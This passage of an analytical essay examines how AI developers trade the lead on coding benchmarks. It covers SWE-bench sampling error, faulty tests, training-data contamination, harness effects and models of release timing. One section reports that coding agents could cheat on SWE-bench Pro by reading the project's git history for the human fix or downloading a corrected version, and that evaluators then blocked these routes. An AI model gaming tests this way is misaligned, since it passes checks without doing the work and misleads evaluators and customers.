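GPT-5 therefore solved about 357 problems. Its score on the full set of 500 would be about 71.5% if it failed all 23 missing problems and about 76.1% if it solved them all. Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% lies inside that range. GPT-5 would have needed to solve at least 16 of the 23 to finish ahead.

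It may well have done so, since a success rate of 74.9% on the missing problems would give it 17. OpenAI removed them because of technical trouble, which doesn't suggest that they are unusually hard. Epoch AI excludes 16 problems for similar reasons, and according to its SWE-bench page, at least one model had solved 11 of those 16 in earlier runs by the benchmark's creators. Leaving them out changes the score of GPT-5 Mini, a smaller model, by only 0.1 points. Omitting problems was also common at the time, and Anthropic itself had used 489 problems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

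Sampling error is a more serious obstacle. The 500 problems stand in for all the software faults that someone could have chosen, and a different 500 would have given a different score. For a model with a true success rate p on n problems, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.745 and n = 500, the standard error is about 1.9 points. For GPT-5, which was tested on slightly fewer problems, it is 2.0. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference between the scores would be about 2.8 points, seven times the gap of 0.4. A lead would have to reach about 5.4 points for us to be 95% confident that it was not due to chance.

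That calculation overstates the uncertainty in the lead, though, because both models were tested on mostly the same problems. If the set happens to contain many easy ones, both scores go up and the difference hardly changes. A more precise method compares the models problem by problem and ignores every problem that both solved or both failed. If one model alone solved b problems and the other alone solved c, the lead is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n.

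For example, suppose the models disagreed on 60 of 500 problems, with GPT-5 alone solving 31 and Claude Opus 4.1 alone solving 29. GPT-5's lead would be 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 points for the cruder method. The lead needed for 95% confidence would fall from 5.4 points to 3.2, or 16 problems, but GPT-5's lead would still be far too small. This method requires the list of problems each model solved, because the two percentage scores don't show where the models disagreed.

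The scores also vary from one run to the next. A score of 74.5% would mean 372.5 problems out of 500, and no whole number out of 477 rounds to 74.9%, so both figures are probably averages over several runs. Averaging makes each score steadier but doesn't remove the luck in which problems were chosen. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* found that the same model in the same harness scored up to 1.2% differently depending on which company's servers ran it.

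The two companies also prepared their models differently. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a prompt that did not help o3. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 both with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering, and published the higher score for each benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the higher score was the one without extended thinking. Choosing the higher of two scores tends to inflate the result slightly. If the two modes were equally good and each score had a random error of one point, the higher score would be too high by 0.56 points on average, which is more than GPT-5's whole lead.

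Running both models in the same harness would remove some of these differences. OpenLM's SWE-bench table lists GPT-5 at 72.5% and Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released on 5 August, at 72.1%, both run in the OpenHands harness. This is slightly better evidence for GPT-5 than the launch scores, but the gap is again 0.4 points, or two problems, so August 2025 should count as a tie.

The change of leader in May 2025 is doubtful for the same reason, since it also rests on 0.4 points. Anthropic's 2.3-point lead in September 2025 is larger but still below the 3.2 points in the example above, and it compares a score on 500 problems with OpenAI's score on 477. Only the two changes of leader in 2024 have margins far beyond sampling error. One compares GPT-4o in someone else's harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Anthropic's own, and the other depends on o3, which had not been released.

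### Faulty tests and remembered answers

By early 2026, the top scores on Verified had nearly stopped rising. OpenAI examined whether this was due to the models or to faults in the problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

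In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests passed only solutions written in a particular way. One problem, from the Python project pylint, involves improving the handling of type hints. Its tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, the tests for one SymPy problem cover three faults, but the description includes only one of them.

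The 59.4% is the share of audited problems that were faulty, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to all of Verified. OpenAI audited only the problems that o3 found difficult, where faults are likely to be concentrated. The 82 faulty problems it found are 16.4% of the full 500. If nobody could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the record at the time. As developers approach such a ceiling, their scores bunch together, and one or two problems can determine who leads.

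But later models exceeded this ceiling. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's SWE-bench leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, or 485 problems solved and 15 failed. Even if all 15 failures were among the 82 faulty problems, the model passed the other 67. It may have guessed unstated details from each project's conventions, as a good programmer sometimes can, and it may also have seen the answers.

OpenAI had already found signs of the second explanation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from the Django project, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from Django's release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, several times the gap between the leading models.

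To see whether other developers had the same issue, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem to draw out details that a model could have learned only in training. All three reproduced specifics of some problems or their solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact change to a line of code after seeing only the problem's identification number.

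These examples show contamination at all three developers, but not how many points each gained from it. If every model gained equally, the scores would be too high but the order would still be right. The examples give no reason to assume equal gains. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found that most models did about equally well on problems from before and after the start of that year, so contamination was probably a much smaller concern then.

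OpenAI also had a commercial interest in abandoning a benchmark on which Anthropic was ahead. But the faults in the pylint and SymPy problems are easy to verify from the published code, and OpenAI reported contamination in its own model first.

### Pro lasted five months

Pro, OpenAI's preferred replacement, had similar faults. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best result on Pro's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then audited the benchmark in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 problems as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these more closely, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, working five to a problem, classified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

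OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. It could be too low, because neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 problems that had passed the filter. Strict tests lower scores by rejecting good solutions, but some tests raise them by checking so little that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

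Some of the 57-point rise may come from harnesses. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), compared a plain harness with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool. The scores differed by 4% for GPT-5.4 but by 25% for the older GPT-5. A developer could therefore have reported a large improvement for GPT-5 by switching harnesses, without any further training.

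CAIS also found that models could cheat. A project's folder normally contains its full history, including changes made after the fault was reported, so a model with access to the command line could look up the human fix. It could also download a corrected version of the program. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that stronger models might find other ways to cheat. Epoch AI takes similar precautions for Verified. If a developer or tester doesn't, the score it reports may partly measure how good the model is at looking up existing fixes.

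### Which leads survive a common harness?

The most useful check is to run rival models in the same harness. SWE-bench's creators did this for Verified in February 2026 with mini-SWE-agent, their command-line harness. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the percentages. Vals AI also used mini-SWE-agent. The developers' claims in the table below come from the sources above and from Steel.dev's SWE-bench leaderboard, which collects self-reported scores.

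| Model | Developer's claim | SWE-bench's run | Vals AI's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 81.4% | 75.6% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 80.9% | 76.8% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 80.6% | no score | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (MiniMax) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 80.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 77.2% | 72.8% | 70.0% |

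Every model scores 1.8 to 7.2 points lower in the common harness than its developer claimed. A different model also leads each column. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest claimed score, Claude Opus 4.5 did best in the run by SWE-bench's creators, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in Vals AI's. The two independent runs differ by 3.0 points on GPT-5.2, although both used mini-SWE-agent. Scores from a shared harness are still inexact because testers use different settings, such as how long the model may reason.

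On Pro, CAIS found that the lead was reversed. OpenAI had claimed 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and Anthropic 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, a 4.3-point lead for OpenAI. In CAIS's plain harness, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, a 6.2-point lead for Anthropic. CAIS also ran GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, where it scored 54.7%, three points below OpenAI's figure and two points below Claude Opus 4.6 in the plain harness.

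This doesn't prove that Claude Opus 4.6 was the better programmer. OpenAI has said that it fine-tunes its models for particular coding products, including Codex CLI, so a plain harness may put them at a disadvantage. As Willison notes, identical instructions allow a fair comparison of models, but they leave out the quality of the harness, which is part of what a customer buys. A developer's own harness doesn't always help, though. On Vals AI's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex.

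Vals AI's results do support a few large leads:

- Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 76.4%, which is 6.4 points more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 from two months earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as Gemini 3 Pro and has exactly the same score, so the lead that Anthropic claimed with 80.9% becomes a tie with Google.
- Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, six points more than GPT-5.5.

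Both margins exceed the 5.4 points we would need even if the errors were independent. We can't confirm most of the smaller leads. GPT-5.5 is only 0.6 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrinks from 2.3 points in the developers' own figures to 1.0.

Claude Opus 5 leads the leaderboard with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek's V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Only four problems separate first from third. The order also changes with the type of problem. Claude Opus 5 solved 90% of the problems that would take an engineer one to four hours, while V4 Pro solved all of them. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that models solve so many of its problems that the scores no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on it.

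It is much easier to show that models improved than to show who was ahead in a given week. In Vals AI's common-harness results, the top score rose from 69.0% for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 about a year later. Contamination may account for part of that 28-point gain, but differences in harness and repeated attempts can't.

### Higher scores without better models

Competitive pressure could raise published scores even if it had no effect on capability. A developer without rivals would still want a good score to attract customers, but would have little reason to care whether it was 74.5% or 74.9%. If a rival has scored 74.7%, only the higher score lets the developer call its model the best. It can often gain the extra 0.4 points by rewriting a prompt, improving the harness, trying more settings or choosing which results to publish, all of which cost far less than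 training a new model.

The claims from the winter of 2025–26 fit this picture. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and GPT-5.2 are within 0.9 points of one another in the developers' figures but span 4.6 points in Vals AI's run. Developers may have adjusted their tests until their scores matched their competitors', or published only scores that looked competitive. But faulty problems could also have caused the bunching by keeping every developer's score below about 84%. A better test would be whether the gap between claimed and independently measured scores widens just after a close rival publishes a higher score.

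There is little direct evidence that developers deliberately tune their models to the tests. The solutions to SWE-bench problems are on public websites that developers use for training, so a model can learn them without anyone intending it. Rivalry might matter if it makes developers less careful about removing such material, but OpenAI's examples of contamination don't show whether it resulted from carelessness or intent.

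Passing the tests without cheating may be only weak evidence that the code is good, as the maintainers in METR's 2026 review found. Later work includes code quality in the score. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes a benchmark of 95 scored problems on which a solution must pass the tests, avoid bloated code and follow the project's practices. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge the quality, and the company tested its original judges against human experts.

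In the July 2026 results, Claude Opus 5 passed the tests on 62.1% of the problems but produced acceptable code on only 34.7%. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, had passed about 44% and produced acceptable code on 30.5%. The newer model therefore gained almost 18 points on the tests, the usual standard, but only about four on the stricter one. Four points is only four problems, so the exact ratio means little, but the advance was still far smaller for someone who had to maintain the code than the test scores alone would suggest.

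In the same results, three models tied on the leaderboard but solved different sets of problems. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced acceptable solutions to 33 problems, but only 13 were common to all three. Together the models solved 55. A customer with one of the other 42 problems would have had good reason to prefer one model over another, despite their equal scores.

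## How much leapfrogging would occur without any reaction

Developers that ignore each other will still take turns in the lead if their models improve at a similar rate and come out on different dates. The developer that released last has had the most time to improve its model, so it usually has the best one. Before treating leapfrogging as a sign of rivalry, we need to compare it with the no-reaction baseline, which is the pattern of releases and lead changes we would expect if no developer responded to any other.

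Coding scores depend too much on test conditions to be compared with such a baseline. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a better measure because it combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or 1.25 points a month.

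### Three companies that ignore each other

In a hypothetical market, three companies each release a model every four months, whatever the others do. Their releases are evenly spaced, so a new model comes out about every 41 days. Each model's score is exactly on the trend of 15 points a year.

| Month | Company | Score | Margin over the previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 150.0 | |
| 1⅓ | B | 151.7 | 1.7 |
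| 2⅔ | C | 153.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | A | 155.0 | 1.7 |
| 5⅓ | B | 156.7 | 1.7 |

Every release sets a record and puts a different company in the lead. The lead changes nine times a year, so each model stays on top for just under six weeks. This looks like a close race, even though none of the companies has paid any attention to the others.

More generally, if N companies each release every T months and the trend rises by g points a month, then

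- the lead changes 12N/T times a year
- each model stays on top for T/N months
- each margin is gT/N points.

The rate of progress, g, affects only the margin of each lead change. The lead would still change nine times a year if all three companies improved twice as fast, or if they slowed to a tenth of the speed. The margin would be 3.3 points each time in the first case and less than 0.2 points in the second. We therefore can't infer how fast AI is progressing from a count of lead changes.

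The example assumes progress of 15 points a year, but the companies might manage only ten if they had no rivals to fear. The lead would change just as often at either rate, so leapfrogging is no evidence that rivalry speeds up progress, though the baseline doesn't rule out that it does.

### Who actually held the lead

Epoch AI worked out which model had the highest ECI at each point after GPT-4's release in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. The median time in the lead for these models was about seven weeks, close to the six weeks in the example.

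The Decoder article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the top model had changed 17 times. The leading company changed fewer times, because OpenAI often replaced its own model at the top.

A model sets a record here if it scores higher, by any margin, than every model released before it. If several models come out on the same day, only the best of them can count. The lead changes when a company other than the previous record holder sets a record. By this rule, the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026 include 17 records after GPT-4. Nine of them changed the leading company, and in the other eight OpenAI beat its own record.

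| Date | New leader | Company | Margin in points | Further records before losing the lead | Company's days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 0.3 | 0 | 40 |
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 1.1 | 1 | 72 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 1.2 | 0 | 84 |
| Sept 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 6.6 | 1 | 200 |
| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 2.0 | 0 | 16 |
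| Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 2.4 | 3 | 216 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 2.8 | 0 | 23 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 2.0 | 3 | 180 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.8 | 0 so far | still ahead on 1 September |

The same-day rule matters for 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. In the scores behind Epoch AI's original analysis, both models beat the old record, and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 0.3 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6. If only the day's best model counts, there are 16 records in total and the leading company changes eight times. If Claude Opus 4.6 also counts, the lead passes from OpenAI to Anthropic and back that day, making 17 records and ten changes.

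In the September scores, Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.1 points short of the old record, so it doesn't count under either rule. Claude Fable 5 moved the other way, from 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro to 0.8 points ahead. Both sets of scores can therefore give a total of 17, but the 17 models differ. Epoch AI acknowledges that some changes at the top are within the index's margin of error.

The lead has changed again since then. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166. Both came out in early September 2026, Fable 5.1 first, so Anthropic beat its own earlier score just before OpenAI overtook it. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top spot with Astra, which does not count as a new record. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart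 (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174.

That makes 20 records since GPT-4, with 11 changes of company and nine cases of a company beating itself. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes of company up to the same score of 174. The extra one may be Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which Fable 5.2 overtook on a different index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If Carbon also briefly led the ECI, the total would be 12. The count of 20 records also stops before GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's newsletter *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model.

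The leader also depends on the index. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI but level with it on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), another organisation that tests models. On Epoch AI's software-engineering benchmarks alone, Astra was three points behind.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The example matches how long leads last but predicts too many changes in the leading company. Three companies that ignore each other would produce nine changes a year. In the 27 months after Claude 3 Opus took the lead, there were eight, or about 3.5 a year. This is below the baseline, so there is no extra leapfrogging to attribute to rivalry. More realistic assumptions bring the baseline closer to the actual rate.

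If the three companies keep their four-month schedules but happen to release 15 days apart, two of every three models lead for only 15 days and the third leads for three months. The schedules alone produce this quick succession, even though the companies may seem to be responding to each other. If each company instead releases at random times, averaging three models a year, the next model comes from the company already in the lead one time in three. On average, the lead then changes hands six times a year, and the leading company breaks its own record three times.

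In the next case, releases are evenly spaced again and all three companies still improve by 15 points a year, but company A has a constant advantage over the other two. If that advantage is two points, B never overtakes A, but C does because it releases later than B. The lead then alternates between A and C. If the advantage is more than 3.3 points, which is less than three months of progress, neither company ever overtakes A.

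Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Chinese developers may still put pressure on American companies, for example by charging less, but a count of lead changes would not reflect any of this pressure because their models never led.

| Case | Records a year | Changes of company a year | Time at the top | Margin in points |
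|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 9 | 9 | 41 days | 1.7 |
| Releases two weeks apart, then a gap | 9 | 9 | 15, 15 and 91 days | 0.6, 0.6 and 3.8 |
| Random dates | 9 | 6 | median 28 days | average 1.7 |
| One company 2 points ahead | 6 | 6 | 81 and 41 days | 3.7 and 1.3 |
| One company 4 points ahead | 3 | 0 | 122 days | 5.0 |
| Actual record, Feb 2024 to June 2026 | 7 | 3.5 | median 48 days | median 2.0 |

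Finally, some models score above or below the trend. If A's model is three points above it, B's next release fails to beat A's model and C's beats it by only 0.3 points, so A leads for 81 days instead of 41. If scores vary around the trend with a standard deviation of two points, a new model has a 28% chance of scoring below the one released just before it. This variation leads to fewer records, and makes the time each model leads and the margin of each record more uneven. Errors in the index have the same effect as real differences in quality.

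Chance can produce lead changes even without any progress. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates developers who publish the highest of their noisy measurements so far, so a published score can rise when the model hasn't improved. If equally good models get random scores, the nth release has a 1/n chance of setting a record. The first nine releases would set 2.8 records on average, counting the first release, but the next nine would add only 0.7. The lead can therefore keep changing year after year only if models keep improving.

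The actual record looks like a mixture of these cases, with irregular dates and one company usually in front. OpenAI held the lead for 80% of the time between February 2024 and June 2026. It set 12 of the 17 records, while Anthropic set three and Google two. If we shuffled those 17 records into a random order, the chance that two neighbours came from the same company would be

(12×11 + 3×2 + 2×1) / (17×16) = 51%

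Given how many records each company set, a random order would contain an average of 7.8 changes of company across the 16 neighbouring pairs. The actual order contains eight, so the companies alternated about as often as chance would predict. This test can't detect a reaction that makes a company set more records, and with so few records it could also miss a modest tendency to alternate.

### Do short stays mean fiercer competition?

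The Decoder suggests two explanations for Epoch AI's data. GPT-4 may have been an outlier that took rivals a long time to match, or the short stays at the top since then may show that competition has become much fiercer.

The second reading is right if "fiercer" means that more companies are close to the frontier. GPT-4 had no equal for almost a year, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all held the lead since. But as the formula T/N shows, having more evenly matched companies shortens stays in the lead even if none of them changes its behaviour. Short stays support the claim that rivalry drives progress only if companies are releasing sooner or improving faster because their rivals are close.

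If competition had kept getting fiercer in that sense, stays at the top should have kept getting shorter. The evidence that they did is weak. The first eight stays after GPT-4's had a median of 47.5 days, and the next eight had a median of 48. The average fell from 58 days to 46, but only because the three longest stays all began in 2024. Claude Fable 5 then led for about twelve weeks, longer than any of the previous eight stays.

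Five of those eight stays ended when another OpenAI model took the top spot. OpenAI might well have hurried out a successor because a rival was catching up, as Gilbert and Newbery's argument about incumbents suggests. It might also have been following its own schedule, or have found a cheaper way to update its models. We can't tell which reason applies from the length of the stay, because it would be the same in each case.

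### Observations that could reveal a reaction

| Observation | What we would expect if developers ignored each other |
|---|---|
| Many lead changes | The same, if several companies are nearly level |
| Short stays at the top | The same, if releases are frequent |
| Small margins | The same, if frequent releases follow a similar trend |
| Release dates that depend on rivals' dates | Each company keeps to its own schedule |
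| Faster progress when rivalry intensifies | No change in the trend |
| Gains concentrated where a rival leads | Gains unrelated to rivals' strengths |

The first three observations can't distinguish rivalry from independent progress. The last three could, although each has other possible causes.

Release dates are the most direct evidence of whether companies react to each other, since a company that ignores its rivals has no reason to bring a launch forward when one of them announces a model. But dates can also cluster because several companies receive new chips at the same time or avoid launching during the same holidays.

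The strongest version of the claim is that competition speeds up overall progress. A change in the trend would be evidence for this only if it coincided with a change in rivalry, such as a new competitor reaching the frontier, and with no other change that could explain it. The ECI began to rise faster in 2024, but developers also started to train reasoning models that year.

If a company redirected effort in reaction to a rival, the evidence would appear in its models' scores on individual skills. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score in mathematics but was behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. If OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic, its next models should improve more than usual in software engineering. They might do so even without a reaction, because a company that is behind in a skill can copy methods that already work, and because customers pay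 for programming help regardless of which company is ahead.

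## Testing whether developers react to each other's releases

We can use an event study to test whether developers' release dates depend on their rivals' dates. In an event study, economists choose a set of events, measure what happens around each one and compare it with what happens at other times. They usually use this method to study share prices. For example, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) measures how prices moved when two Chinese AI models came out.

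### An event study of release dates

To test whether OpenAI and Google react to Anthropic, we can count the days from each notable Anthropic release to the next notable release by either rival, then average those waits. If the two rivals each made six notable releases a year at random times, the average wait would be about 30 days.

To see how much this average varies by chance, we move each rival's whole calendar by a random number of weeks and calculate the average wait again. This preserves the gaps between a company's own releases and the day of the week each model came out. We repeat this 10,000 times to get a set of average waits that can't reflect any reaction to Anthropic. If the real average wait is shorter than almost all of them, chance is a poor explanation for it.

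We have to decide in advance which releases are notable and how long a delay still counts as a reaction, because if we chose the period after looking at the release dates, we could find a reaction almost anywhere. Taboga's study shows how hard it is to choose the period. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but Taboga measured prices from 24 to 27 January because market commentary dated the reaction to those days. For Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, he used 15 to 17 July. He calls these boundaries somewhat arbitrary. Both periods also fell in an earnings season, so he doesn't claim that the releases caused the price changes.

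### How often releases coincide by chance

Suppose again that two rivals each make six notable releases a year at random times. A week on either side of an event, plus the day itself, is 15 days. The chance that at least one rival release falls in that period is

1 − e^(−12 × 15/365) = 39%

So about 39% of a developer's releases would have a rival's release within a week, even if developers never reacted to each other. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 came just one week after Anthropic's latest model, but that timing alone is little evidence that OpenAI was reacting. Journalists also tend to mention a rival's launch when there has just been one, and seldom report the absence of one.

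Detecting a reaction on this scale takes a lot of data. A developer with six notable releases a year makes 18 in three years, and about seven of these would fall within a week of a rival's release by chance. At least 11 would have to do so before the probability of getting that many by chance fell below 5%. A modest tendency to react could easily go unnoticed.

Much closer coincidences are rarer, but they are made more likely by companies' shared preference for launching on working days and at hours when journalists and customers are awake. The last column below assumes that every launch falls on one of 250 working days a year and within the same four hours of the day.

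| A rival releases a model | Random dates and times | Shared working days and hours |
|---|---|---|
| within a week on either side | 39% | 41% |
| on the same day | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| within an hour on either side | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Companies' shared launch habits hardly affect the first row, but they make releases within an hour of each other about eight times as likely. For example, if every company launched at exactly ten in the morning, any two releases on the same day would be within minutes of each other.

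If three developers each made six notable releases a year, the shared habits in the table would produce an average of 0.19 pairs a year released within an hour of each other, or roughly one pair every five years. The probability of at least two such pairs in one year would be about 2%. If each developer made twelve notable releases, there would be four times as many possible pairs, and the probability would rise to 18%. Counting every small model as a notable release therefore makes such coincidences more likely.

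Conferences and governments can also cause releases to fall close together. A developer that launches models at its own annual conference fixes the date long in advance, so it is best to exclude those launches or to shift calendars by only a few weeks, which keeps each launch in its season. Government intervention is harder to allow for. Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) reported that the US government had asked Anthropic to take down models over security concerns and OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), confirms that the company began with a small preview in June at the government's request. According to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026), the public release followed on 9 July, days after Anthropic had relaunched Claude Fable 5. An event study would count OpenAI's release as a possible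 reaction to Anthropic's, although the government had influenced both companies' plans.

### What a developer can change in the time available

Even a coincidence that chance can't explain wouldn't show how a developer reacted. In pretraining, a developer first trains a model on a huge amount of text and other data. In post-training, it teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. It then tests the model, often with selected customers. The limits below are rough and will differ among companies.

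| Time since the rival's release | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|
| Minutes or hours | The moment of launch, the announcement, the price |
| Days | The launch date, the harness, the choice of scores to publish |
| Weeks | Some post-training, the number of people working on the release |
| Months | The pretraining, and so the whole model |

A model's knowledge cut-off, the date after which its training data contains little, helps to place it on this scale. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, six days after Google's Gemini 3, but the model's reliable knowledge ends in March 2025, about eight months before Gemini 3 came out. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) called the model an attempt to retake the lead in coding, which may describe only the marketing.

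We can't tell from the cut-off when training ended. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share a cut-off of 30 September 2024, but OpenAI released GPT-5.1 more than thirteen months later. A developer can continue post-training long after it stops collecting text, so an old cut-off rules out a reaction in most of the pretraining but not in later stages of training.

Press reports have described each of the four sequences below as one developer responding to another. The last column gives the chance that a particular rival with six notable releases a year would follow so soon. For the two shortest gaps, the calculation uses shared working hours.

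| Earlier release | Later release | Gap | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 days | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | within an hour | 0.5% |
| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 8 days | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | minutes to an hour | 0.5% |

### Gemini 3, the "code red" and GPT-5.2

On 1 December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) describes the memo, based on a report by the news site The Information. Altman wrote that OpenAI would put more resources into ChatGPT and delay other projects, including its advertising plans. He also promised a new reasoning model for the following week and wrote that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11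 December.

Accounts of how OpenAI chose GPT-5.2's release date conflict. BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* relayed a report by The Verge that OpenAI had moved the release forward from later in December under pressure from competitors. 9to5Mac, also citing The Verge, gave the new date as 9 December. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, denied that the code red was the reason for releasing the model that week. She told reporters that it had helped with the release, but that the company had been building GPT-5.2 "for many months". *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) also quotes her as saying "We don't turn around these models in just a week." Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) cites OpenAI executives as saying that the company works on several releases at once and that GPT-5.2 was not a response to Gemini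 3.

The date remains uncertain because OpenAI had an interest in not appearing rushed and The Verge's sources were anonymous. The memo doesn't resolve this, because OpenAI had settled on the following week by 1 December but could have moved the date at any time in the 13 days since Gemini 3 came out.

The accounts agree better about the model itself. Kahn concludes that OpenAI completed it before the code red, because selected customers had been testing it for "several weeks". OpenAI may still have completed it after Gemini 3, which came out only 23 days before GPT-5.2. The knowledge cut-off is stronger evidence that work on the model began before Gemini 3's release. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, gives it as 31 August 2025, 79 days before Gemini 3 and eleven months later than the cut-off of GPT-5.1. OpenAI must have trained the model on a good deal of newer material, and its head of training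 research said that pretraining was among the things the company had improved. OpenAI could not have done all this in the three weeks between the two releases.

If The Verge was right, OpenAI brought the release of a nearly finished model forward by at most 20 days, the time between 11 December and the end of the month. GPT-5.2 Pro beat the previous ECI record by 2.0 points, so the public would have had access to that improvement up to 20 days early.

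The code red could have improved GPT-5.2 slightly in the last ten days of its development, for example by putting more people on the remaining faults, but Simo said the extra resources went to ChatGPT in general. Any larger benefit would have come in later models, where it would be hard to separate from the effects of new chips and methods. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had used code reds before to concentrate on a single goal. A list of those earlier dates would show whether code reds usually follow a rival's release.

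### An hour apart on 5 February 2026

According to IBM, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. *OpenAI counters Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.3 Codex*, in The Indian Express, presented OpenAI's launch as a response to Anthropic's, while OODA Loop wrote that OpenAI had timed its launch to coincide with Anthropic's. Neither article gives evidence of what OpenAI knew about Anthropic's release or when it knew.

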